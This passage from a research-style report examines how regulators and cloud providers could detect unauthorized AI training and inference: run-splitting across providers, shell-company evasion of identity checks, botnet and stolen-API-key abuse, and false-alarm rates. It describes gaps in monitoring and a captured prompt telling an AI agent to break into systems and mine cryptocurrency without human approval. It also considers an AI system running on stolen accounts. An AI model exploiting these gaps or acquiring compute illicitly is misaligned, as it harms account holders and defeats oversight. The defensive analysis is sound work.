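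Their case is weaker for simultaneous jobs. They relied on experiments with models of up to a billion weights, in which spreading out the training reduced traffic by a factor of about 500. They argued that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave large exchanges at regular intervals, so they suggested limiting data exchange to a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of ordinary training. If that means three orders of magnitude, a run that cut its traffic 10,000-fold would stay under the limit. A lower limit would catch it, but would also flag more customers who copy large files between clouds for ordinary reasons.

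Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently. It would also work less well on a hundred small jobs than on ten large ones.

### What competing providers would have to share

When each part of a run stays below the speed limit, no provider can detect the structuring alone. To add the parts together, providers or a central body would need several facts about each large job:

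- an identifier for the customer that is the same at every provider;
- when the job started and stopped;
- the number and type of chips, and the estimated FLOP;
- how much data the job exchanged with machines at other providers, and when.

The identifier does not have to be the customer's name. Traffic records are harder to arrange, because two providers have to match their logs to show that a transfer from one reached the other. Providers compete for the same customers, so sharing business details could break antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest reducing this risk by having companies send information to the government without receiving any in return.

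They also propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere, but would learn nothing about its competitor's other customers.

The weakness is that the condition "close to the threshold" can miss a workload split among providers. In the four-provider example, each provider sees only 31% of the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Egan suggest internal warnings at 50% and 80%, but none of the four would reach even the lower level. They also propose counting, every six months, how much computing customers in each country rent. This might show an unusual rise but wouldn't identify the customer.

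Heim and colleagues argue that structuring, or splitting a run across providers to stay below the threshold at each, becomes impractical when the run is far above the threshold. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need more than ten providers to stay below 10^26 at each, and few companies have that much capacity to rent out. But a run only slightly over the threshold, such as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would need only two providers.

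### Checking who the customer is

All of this depends on recognizing the same customer in different places. Compute providers would adopt know-your-customer checks from banks to establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. They consider thorough checks feasible because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

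Shell companies are the most direct way around these checks. If one developer rents through four of them, the method that Seferis and Fist propose counts four customers and does not add their jobs together. Heim and Egan therefore want providers to record each customer's key staff and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. They expected this to be easy in the US, where companies would have to report their owners to the government from 2024. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

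A reseller rents chips in bulk and rents them out again, so the provider has verified the reseller but not the people using the machines. One large account might contain hundreds of small users or a single large one. To tell which, the provider could check whether the reseller's machines exchange data as one cluster, but it would still need the reseller to name the user. Executive Order 14110, now rescinded, called for rules that would have made foreign resellers of US cloud services identify their customers.

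Identity documents can also be fake. Heim and colleagues noted that by early 2024 a website was already claiming to use neural networks to produce convincing photographs of fake identity cards. A genuine customer can lose control of its account, so a check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account months later.

These checks are of little use when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, such as a developer and a cloud company that has invested in it. Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and, in some cases, direct inspection by the regulator.

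## Spotting computing spread over many hijacked machines

Someone who can't buy chips or pass a provider's identity checks might hijack other people's computers instead. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that one operator controls, usually through a command server. Each owner sees only their own machines, and each machine may do so little extra work that its owner never notices.

Security companies have hunted botnets for two decades, and much of their recent evidence concerns cryptojacking. SC Media cites an early Google report in which intruders were mining cryptocurrency on 86% of compromised cloud machines. Miners are easier to notice than most intruders, which may have raised that share.

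A cryptocurrency miner repeats one calculation, called a hash, with slightly different inputs until a result meets a target. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out the work and divides the reward. Both the repetition and the contact with a pool make mining easier to detect.

### Signs on the machine

Heavy processor use is an unreliable sign of mining. *CryptoGuard* (2025), which proposes a detector for Linux cloud machines, tests a rule that flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. At best, the rule caught 81.2% of samples of XMRig, a common mining program. It would also flag a lot of legitimate software.

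Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, instead used the processor's performance counters, which record events such as memory reads and wrongly predicted branches. Because a miner keeps repeating the same calculation, it produces a recognizable mix of events.

The team recorded 28 kinds of event on two laptops, ten times a second, while the laptops mined 11 cryptocurrencies or did 11 other demanding tasks, such as video calls and molecular simulation. This gave 1,100 half-minute recordings per laptop. A random forest classified the test recordings with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings worked almost as well, and the classifier also recognized Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data.

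These scores come from laboratory tests in which Gangwal and colleagues ran each program by itself and restarted the laptop between recordings. They had only 550 recordings of permitted work per laptop, so even a perfect score is compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, a monitor that checked a computer every 30 seconds would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Recordings from one processor model were also useless on another, so a company would need new recordings for each model it owns.

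*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detected cryptocurrency mining on GPUs with a $3 magnetic sensor attached to the outside of the computer. The sensor picks up the magnetic field of the GPU's power cables, much as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does. Even an intruder with full control of the machine can't switch the sensor off remotely.

A GPU computes hashes in batches of equal size, and each batch causes a pulse in the current. The pulse rate is therefore

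pulses per second = hashes per second ÷ hashes per batch

A GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, computes about 33 million hashes a second in batches of 22,400. At one pulse per batch, that gives 1,473 pulses a second. Across 14 GPU models, the calculated pulse rate differed from the measured one by 4.5% on average. Knowing the expected pulse rate raised the detection rate from 90.0% to 98.6% and cut false positives from 2.4% to 0.3%.

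Xiao and colleagues had 18,998 one-second recordings of mining and 57,820 of 80 other tasks, and their classifier's false-positive rate was at most 0.69% on every GPU model. However, they trained and tested it on the same GPU models, all of them consumer cards. The sensor also has to be close to the machine, although the detection rate was still above 91.5% at 24 centimeters with a metal case. A cloud company would probably need a sensor on every server, and nobody has shown that the method would work in a rack where other servers produce similar fields.

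### Signs in the network

A network monitor can cover a whole organization without any software installed on its computers. The simplest method is to compare outgoing connections with a list of known mining pools and command servers. Such lists are always incomplete, but *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) found that they protect users better than earlier research had assumed. The study identified 91 million mining-related transactions in six months of 2018 traffic from research networks and a mobile provider. A few services received most of the connections, so a short list could block most of the mining the study found.

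Lists are less useful when miners connect through private relays whose addresses nobody has published. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for mining in the size and timing of encrypted packets. More than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of ordinary packets. On traffic collected in advance, the classifier had a detection rate of 99%.

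The classifier did less well on a campus network. Over six hours, Shi and colleagues captured 28,074 encrypted connections, of which 150 were mining. They knew the mining pools' addresses beforehand, so they could count the misses. Set to a sensitive threshold, the classifier caught 132 of the 150 (88%). It also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the other 27,924, or about 1,075 connections, so only 11% of its alarms were correct.

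A second step then removed all the false alarms. For each suspicious connection, the system contacts the remote server as a miner would and checks whether it replies like a mining pool. In a separate test, 147 of 149 known pool addresses replied. The other two served miners running in web browsers and seemed to answer only registered users.

A pool that didn't respond to unknown clients would escape this check, though most pools in the study didn't try to evade it. Confirming that a pool exists also doesn't prove that the mining is unauthorized. Shi and colleagues point out that their system can't tell a researcher who studies mining from someone who mines for profit.

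### Checks by the cloud host

A cloud company can look into a customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, where an intruder inside the machine usually can't interfere. Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection does this. It scans a machine's memory for code that matches known mining programs, first when the customer creates the machine and then every 30 minutes. The scan uses none of the customer's processor time.

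Google's description includes no detection rate or false-positive rate. At launch, Google left the service off by default to avoid false alarms, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Google now turns it on automatically for customers who pay for its premium security package.

The service can't scan Google's Confidential VMs because they encrypt their memory. Using confidential computing to make telemetry trustworthy therefore also prevents the host from scanning memory for an intruder.

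### How long the hijackers lasted

Cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much detection depends on who is monitoring. In one campaign, intruders used stolen logins to mine cryptocurrency on Amazon's cloud, and the miners were running within 10 minutes of the break-in (The Hacker News, 2025). AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* dates the start of the campaign to November 2, 2025, the day Amazon's monitoring first detected it. Amazon could compare activity across accounts, which an individual customer could not do. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* explains that Amazon's engineers noticed the same techniques in several customers' accounts.

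Discovery took longer when the machines belonged to many unrelated owners. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes PoeLLM, malware that mined cryptocurrency mainly on servers running AI software. Its earliest trace dates from April 13, 2026, and researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen, found it about seven weeks later, in early June. They were investigating a flaw in an unrelated product when one victim contacted a command server and began scanning for other targets.

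Lumen could then look for other machines that contacted the same server. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a known mining service. The operator had used 12 command servers in turn. Three were still active when Lumen published its report, although the company says it had blocked all traffic to them.

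Lumen says it can link new servers to a campaign while the campaign is still forming, by watching how the servers communicate and how quickly the operator replaces them. The company is describing its own service and gives no measured detection rate. In the PoeLLM case, Lumen still needed a chance observation to get started.

Some operators last much longer. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a mining operation that had begun by the end of 2023 and still had working miners when the researchers documented it. They tracked its income on the mining pools' public web pages, which showed that four accounts had received 27.88 units of the cryptocurrency Monero.

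Intrusions can also begin before most owners react to a newly disclosed flaw. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that in the second half of 2025, intruders increasingly got in through software flaws that customers had not yet fixed. Several groups were using one such flaw to install miners within 48 hours of its disclosure in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*.

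### Why these figures flatter the detectors

As with the raids on illegal cryptocurrency mines, these cases cover only the hijackers that somebody found. Suppose 100 botnets start up, investigators find 60 of them after an average of two months, and the other 40 run for two years and then shut down unnoticed. The published average would be two months, but the true average would be more than ten. Nobody knows how many botnets are never found, so the published durations can't be corrected.

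The number of machines in a botnet is uncertain even after investigators have found it. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes the botnet's control panel, which the security company QiAnXin photographed in July 2026. One counter showed 17,700 total installations, while another showed 95,700 in the previous 24 hours. The panel also showed two figures for active machines, 12 and 16. QiAnXin's own sensors recorded about 139 addresses a day spreading the malware, but they record only the attacks that reach them. NadMesh also avoids machines it identifies as possible traps set by researchers.

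The campus experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew how much mining there was to find. A cloud company could do the same by running harmless test miners on some of its own machines and counting how many its security team notices. That would measure the team's detection rate, at least for miners similar to the test ones.

### How AI work differs from mining

Several of the signs that expose miners would be missing if a hijacker ran AI models instead. There is no short list of suspicious destinations, because thousands of legitimate companies exchange data with model services all day. A training run doesn't need a public pool, and it leaves no public record of payments. Probing a suspicious server wouldn't help much, since a private server that coordinates training doesn't need to respond to unknown machines.

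AI software is also less suspicious than mining software. A mining program on a hospital's server is almost certainly unauthorized, but the hospital may have installed a program that runs language models. Google's memory scan could recognize such a program without identifying who was using it. *MagTracer* would not flag AI training, because Xiao and colleagues included 9,204 recordings of it among their examples of permitted work.

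Memory makes the hijacker's task harder. Take a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Running it with 16-bit numbers takes 2 bytes per weight, or 14 gigabytes. Training it usually takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight itself;
- 2 for its gradient;
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight;
- 8 for the optimizer's state.

That comes to 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a typical H100, and it doesn't include the intermediate results. Most hijacked devices have far less memory. OffSeq's *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers*, an automated summary of Lumen's findings, puts one botnet at over 2 million Android devices, many of them television boxes. These boxes can relay traffic but typically have only a few gigabytes of memory. A defender looking for training on hijacked machines could therefore concentrate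 on the much smaller number with large GPUs.

Training also produces far more traffic. In one of Shi and colleagues' recordings, Monero mining produced 65,152 packets in 1,597 minutes, or about 41 a minute. At roughly 90 bytes each, that is

41 × 90 × 1,440 minutes ≈ 5.3 million bytes a day

Suppose each hijacked machine had enough memory to train its own copy of the 7-billion-weight model. Each machine would send and receive a 14-gigabyte update after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, there are 8,640 exchanges a day. The methods described earlier for training across distant sites could reduce this traffic by a factor of about 10,000. The row for running the model assumes 10,000 requests a day and 8 kilobytes of text for each request and its answer.

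| Work on one machine | Network traffic per day |
|---|---:|
| Mining Monero | 5.3 MB |
| Running the model | 80 MB, plus 14 GB once to download it |
| Training, with an exchange after every step | 242 TB |
| Training, with 10,000 times less traffic | 24 GB |

Even the reduced training traffic is about 4,600 times the miner's. Half of it, 12 gigabytes a day, is uploads, which would stand out on most home or office connections. That much might go unnoticed on a busy server. But if 3,400 servers exchanged updates with one coordinating server, that server would handle about 82 terabytes a day, and a network company like Lumen would have a good chance of noticing.

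A botnet of that size would also be too slow to train a leading model. If each of the 3,400 servers had a GPU that sustained 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 years. The assumption that every server has a GPU is generous, because hundreds of PoeLLM's victims were running a PDF converter or a tool for storing code, neither of which needs one. Owners would repair or replace many of the machines long before the run finished.

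Running a finished model on hijacked machines is much more practical than training one, and harder to detect. Each machine can work alone, and its load varies with demand, unlike a cryptocurrency miner's. The clearest sign is the 14-gigabyte model download, but it happens only once, and a server that already holds a model may not need it.

Many such servers are easy to reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running open-source AI models. About 23,000 of them were online persistently and produced most of the activity. The owner can't use chip readings to tell an outsider's requests from their own, so they would have to spot them in the server's logs, much as a company does when someone steals its access to a hosted model.

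## Spotting stolen access to hosted models

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Each request must identify the account to bill, usually with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password for programs. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense.

To spot stolen access, the provider has to look at who is sending requests, how much they spend and what they ask for. Power and chip readings can't expose this kind of theft because the provider's servers process requests from many customers together. A stolen request runs on the same chips and in the same program as a legitimate one.

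### Stolen keys under observation

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 after finding intruders testing stolen credentials on ten AI services. One test left an unusual error in Amazon's cloud activity log, and Sysdig published a rule that raises an alarm when this error appears.

Sysdig warned that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. This was a calculated worst case, not a measured loss. It assumed that a thief used Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at the maximum permitted rate in four of Amazon's regions:

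500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

A follow-up, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), raised the worst-case cost to more than $100,000 a day for a newer model. It also measured intruders' actual use, which was usually a few hundred requests a day but reached 61,000 requests in three hours on July 11, 2024.

Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the security company Permiso investigated the abuse of several organizations' Amazon accounts. None of the organizations had turned on full logging of model use, and Amazon's default logs leave out prompts and answers, so the victims couldn't see what the thieves had done. Permiso then published one of its own keys as bait, with full logging turned on.

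A sex-chat service was using the key within minutes and made more than 75,000 requests in two days. Amazon's bill for the experiment was $3,500, or about $1,750 a day, which is about 4% of Sysdig's first worst case.

Amazon's automated systems found the published key, warned Permiso and restricted what the key could do. But the restrictions didn't cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, so the abuse continued until Amazon restricted the account further. Amazon complained that Permiso had deliberately ignored its warnings, but still added Bedrock to the services it blocks when a key leaks.

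### Prohibited images at Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. Its investigation then showed that a group had stolen the keys. The complaint doesn't date the first theft, so the time to discovery is unknown. It gives the loss only as "at least $5,000", the minimum for a claim under the US computer fraud law.

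Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139, names four defendants in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and says the company was preparing criminal referrals.

Microsoft's monitoring software classifies prompts and outputs and checks for repeated abuse, and authorized employees can review what it flags. Microsoft stores the material for up to 30 days, though some approved customers can turn this monitoring off. The complaint also lists three users who allegedly had unlawful access but didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so a content filter would have had nothing to flag.

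### Million-dollar bills in 2026

Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, reported the largest well-documented loss. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving one organization with nearly $1 million in charges.

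That is about $2 a request, compared with less than 5 cents in Permiso's test, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the loss. Google did not explain how this victim noticed. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, which Google thinks probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and canceled the keys.

A smaller company reported losing $82,314 in 48 hours on an account that normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* took the figures from the developer's Reddit post. On average, the thief spent the account's usual monthly amount about every six minutes. The developer's team found the problem, deleted the key and switched off the service, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. Google reportedly replied that customers are responsible for protecting their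 keys.

### A server with no honest users

Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service but had no real model to steal. Every outside request was suspicious because nobody had a legitimate reason to use the service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy logged more than 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses. This total is not a count of thefts, because most of the requests were attempts to find a model, try stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files.

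In one request, the operators of an AI attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions told the model to find new targets, break into them and secretly mine cryptocurrency there. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec recorded the instructions and published its findings in October 2026.

### What each signal misses

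| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | A sharp rise in cost | Small thefts, and large ones until the charges appear |
| Quota jump or newly enabled service | Preparation for heavy use | Thieves who use what the victim has already enabled |
| New region or address | A login from a place where the company has no staff | Thieves who appear to connect from a familiar place |
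| Failed permission check | Someone testing what a key can do | Keys that already have the necessary permissions |
| Leaked-key scan | Keys published online | Keys stolen from private systems |
| Decoy | Thieves who are searching for access | Thieves who already have a real account |
| Content log | Prohibited or unusual requests | Ordinary requests from the wrong person |

Failed permission checks and quota jumps can give a warning before the expensive use begins. In a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike, the cloud service initially blocked an intruder from using its AI models. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that the intruder then gained higher permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, before the service began limiting the rate. An alert on the first refusal could have given the victim more time to respond. But developers also trigger refusals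 by mistake, so treating each one as an attack would raise many false alarms.

In another of Mandiant's cases, an intruder enabled new AI services in a victim's cloud account and requested a larger GPU quota, according to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article on Google's September 2026 threat report. Most companies make such requests rarely enough that a person could approve each one.

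Scanning for leaked keys has to be fast. When Entro Labs published working Amazon keys as a test, intruders began probing them after 17 minutes on average and 9 at the fastest, GBHackers (2025) reports. A scanner can also find a key and wrongly treat it as harmless. Willison (2026) describes Google keys that developers had put on public web pages to display maps. If someone later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the old key could also be used to run it. Truffle Security, a security company, found 2,863 such keys. Its *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began rejecting unrestricted keys in June 2026 and planned to replace the old type entirely by September.

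Content logs give the most detail, but a victim who switches them on after a theft can't recover the earlier prompts. Some thieves check for content logging and avoid accounts that use it, which protects those accounts, but the thieves then move on to other victims. Sysdig also saw intruders turn content logging off. Amazon's basic activity log still recorded which account called which model, as well as the command that turned content logging off, so a company can set an alarm for that command.

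Spending and behavior alerts both need a baseline of normal use, which many companies don't have yet. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, made this point to the Financial Times, as summarized in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Companies are still working out how much AI they will use, so a thief's requests can pass for a new project. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that a thief using 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one with modest use might go unnoticed.

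### How long a daily alert lets a thief run

Suppose a company checks its AI spending every midnight and triggers an alert if the charges recorded since the previous check are at least $1,000 higher than usual. Charges appear in its records six hours after use, and staff need two hours to read an alert and cancel the key.

If a thief spends r dollars an hour, it takes 1,000 ÷ r hours to run up the extra $1,000. In the best case for the company, the last of that money appears in the records just before midnight:

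shortest run = 1,000 ÷ r + 6 + 2 hours

If the total falls just short of $1,000 at midnight, the thief gets another day:

longest run = 1,000 ÷ r + 6 + 24 + 2 hours

The first row below uses the average rate in the Jet Night case, and the second uses the rate in Permiso's test:

| Thief's spending | Shortest run | Longest run | Loss in the longest run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $125,000 an hour | 8 hours | 32 hours | $4 million |
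| $73 an hour | 22 hours | 46 hours | $3,300 |
| $30 an hour | No alert | No alert | $720 a day until someone notices |

Checking every hour would cut the fastest thief's longest run to 9 hours, but the loss would still be about $1.1 million. Most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for the charges to appear. Counting requests or tokens as they arrive avoids that delay.

A spending limit that the provider enforces on every request is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert. With a limit of $5,000 a day, a thief could spend no more than that. But a thief who uses up the allowance also shuts out the company's own staff and customers. The limit should cover the whole organization, because intruders can get around limits on individual accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who did so while watching the victim's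 billing page.

These protections often depend on the customer. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* notes that cloud platforms can warn of unusual spending, but only if the customer has set up the alerts. It adds that Google recommends having both security staff and the finance department review billing data.

### Who publishes the evidence

Security companies supply much of this evidence, and they choose which cases to publish. Sysdig recommends its own detection software in its first report. Large bills also attract more attention than small ones, so the published losses are probably higher than the typical loss. Several news outlets repeated the $1 million figure in November 2026, but they all relied on the same Google and Mandiant report.

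Researchers who read thieves' prompts learn mostly about careless thieves, because careful ones avoid accounts that log content. As with botnets, nobody can tell from published cases what share of thefts go unnoticed, but a company could test its own detection by having trusted staff use keys as a thief would.

### An AI system that uses stolen accounts

The tool Symantec captured was built to run an AI agent on stolen access. People wrote its instructions and the decoy didn't carry them out, so the case shows what the operators intended but not what the agent could do. However, *Proof Over Prediction*, from Zenity, which also sells AI security products, reports that intruders have used exposed AI services to run agents against real targets.

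If each of the agent's 100,000 steps took one request, the job would cost about $4,700 at the average price per request in Permiso's test and $200,000 at the price in the Jet Night case. Spread over a week, the cheaper job would cost about $670 a day, too little to trigger the alert in the example above.

Canceling one key might only interrupt the agent. LB.ua reports that some sellers of stolen accounts promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the first one. An AI system that relied on stolen accounts would need a steady supply of them, and each new account would be another chance to detect it with a scanner, a permission check or a decoy.

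The model provider could connect these events across accounts, as Amazon did with the cryptojacking campaign on its cloud. The instructions Symantec captured came with about 74 tool definitions, which describe the programs the agent could call. If the same long set of definitions appeared in the accounts of several unrelated customers, the provider would have good reason to investigate. But to find the match, it would have to examine customers' prompts, which many customers have legitimate reasons to keep private.

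An AI system would need chips as well as a key to run its own weights or a model that no provider hosts. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes suspected state-linked intruders who installed a downloadable model inside victims' cloud accounts. This avoided some of the monitoring by commercial AI services, so detection depended more on the victims' own controls. But running a model on rented GPUs leaves evidence that using stolen access to a hosted model does not. New machines appear in the victim's account, and the cloud provider can read the activity of their chips.

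## Setting the alarm threshold when almost all AI work is legitimate

A large cloud company may run a million AI jobs, nearly all of them permitted. A detector that wrongly flags a few percent of permitted jobs would raise tens of thousands of false alarms, and the few real violations would be hard to find among them.

### Precision when violations are rare

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a job picked at random is unauthorized and raises an alarm is b × d. The chance that it is permitted and raises an alarm is (1 − b) × f. By Bayes' rule, precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

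precision = (b × d) ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose ten jobs in a million are unauthorized training and, for now, that none of the permitted jobs is training. With a detection rate of 99% and the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

- true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms = 999,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,600
- precision = 9.9 ÷ 30,610 ≈ 0.03%

A lower false-positive rate helps enormously:

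| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.06% | 9.9 | 30,600 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

Catching more violations hardly matters by comparison, since catching all of them would add only 0.1 true alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct, a detector needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate. A real detector would also do worse than the table shows, because it would miss more violations as its threshold rose.

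Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) analyzes the same problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It assumes a small office network with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, each affecting ten entries. Even if the software caught every break-in and falsely flagged only one in 100,000 harmless entries, only 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day for two real ones.

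Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of industrial plants suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. He also repeated the old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when false alarms have made the guards careless. A customer hiding a training run could exploit the same weakness by first running lawful jobs that set off the detector.

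### Why laboratory precision doesn't carry over

Bayes' rule is simpler when written with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (d ÷ f)

For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, d ÷ f is 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. An alarm multiplies the odds by 32, but the result depends on where the odds started:

| Share of work that is training | Precision |
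|---:|---:|
| 54% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 0.03% |

The top row reproduces the reported precision. Training made up 62% of the test runs, and the lower share of 54% probably comes from counting time windows instead of runs. The factor of 32 could change too, because a real data center runs kinds of work the test did not include.

The classifier also gives each window a probability of being training, which is easy to misread because Rahman and Tajdari gave training and other work equal total weight when fitting the classifier. An output of 99% therefore means odds of 99 to 1 only if the two were equally likely to begin with. If only one job in 100,000 is unauthorized training, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to about 100,000, or a chance of about 0.1%.

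### From one chip to a hundred thousand

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

One alarm is too little data to estimate a rate precisely, though. If alarms occur at random, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.003 to 0.63 alarms per chip per hour, or 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. For chips running declared inference, the upper limit of 6.3 given earlier would mean 630,000 alarms an hour.

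The error rate can also change from day to day. At the same threshold, Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. It also flagged five of 850 windows of declared answer-writing, each the first in its recording. If job starts cause errors elsewhere too, a provider with many short jobs would have more errors than expected from its chip-hours. The monitor's three-out-of-five rule should prevent many of these errors from becoming alarms.

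More data would narrow the range. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor runs for n hours without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate is below 3 ÷ n per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that a chip raises less than one false alarm a year therefore takes three chip-years without one, or about 26 hours on 1,000 chips. Those chips would have to run a realistic variety of jobs, since a thousand copies of one job could all give the same result. Even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 270 a day on 100,000 chips.

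### More legitimate computing, more false alarms

If the false-positive rate stays fixed, false alarms grow as fast as legitimate work. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. This estimate covers only new capacity, but if sales keep growing at that rate, the total in use will eventually grow about as fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total tripled in 2025.

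Suppose the number of legitimate jobs grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of unauthorized ones stays at ten:

| Years from now | Jobs | False alarms at 3.06% | Precision | False-positive rate that would keep false alarms at 30,600 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 million | 30,600 | 0.032% | 3.06% |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 76,500 | 0.013% | 1.22% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 191,000 | 0.005% | 0.49% |
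| 3 | 15.6 million | 478,000 | 0.002% | 0.20% |

If legitimate work grew 2.5-fold each year, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate by 60% a year to keep investigators' workload steady. If violations grew equally fast and the detector stayed the same, precision would not change, but investigators would have 2.5 times as many alarms as the year before.

The number of jobs may grow more slowly than total computing power, because chips are becoming more powerful and jobs are getting larger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, through the chip company Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. If each chip had its own monitor, the number of alarms would grow with the number of chips.

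### The unknown base rate

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption because, as with botnets, we can't tell from published cases how many violations go unnoticed. Stolen accounts and hijacked servers show that the rate of theft isn't zero, but they are little evidence of how often companies train models in secret.

Counting alarms won't reveal the rate of unauthorized workloads either. With 30,600 false alarms expected, chance alone typically moves the total by about 170 in either direction, which is enough to hide ten real ones. A small error in the assumed false-positive rate would also hide them, since a rate of 3.07% instead of 3.06% would produce 100 more false alarms.

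The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist if nobody was likely to find one. If a regulator had a 2% chance of discovering any given secret training run, it would miss all of ten such runs 82% of the time (0.98^10). Someone who started out giving a 50% probability to no runs and 50% to ten should therefore raise the probability of no runs to only 55% after the regulator finds nothing. If the chance of discovering each run were 90%, finding nothing would be almost conclusive.

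Thorough inspections of randomly chosen jobs can put an upper limit on the base rate of violations. If inspectors check n jobs and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3 ÷ n. If they find none in 3,000 jobs, the rate could still be as high as 1,000 violations per million jobs. Ruling out a rate above ten per million would take 300,000 inspections, or twice as many if inspectors recognized only half of the violations they saw.

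A regulator has to plan for a range of base rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision (the share of alarms that are real violations) is about 0.1% if one job in a million is a violation, 9% if a hundred are, and 50% if a thousand are.

### Watching for longer

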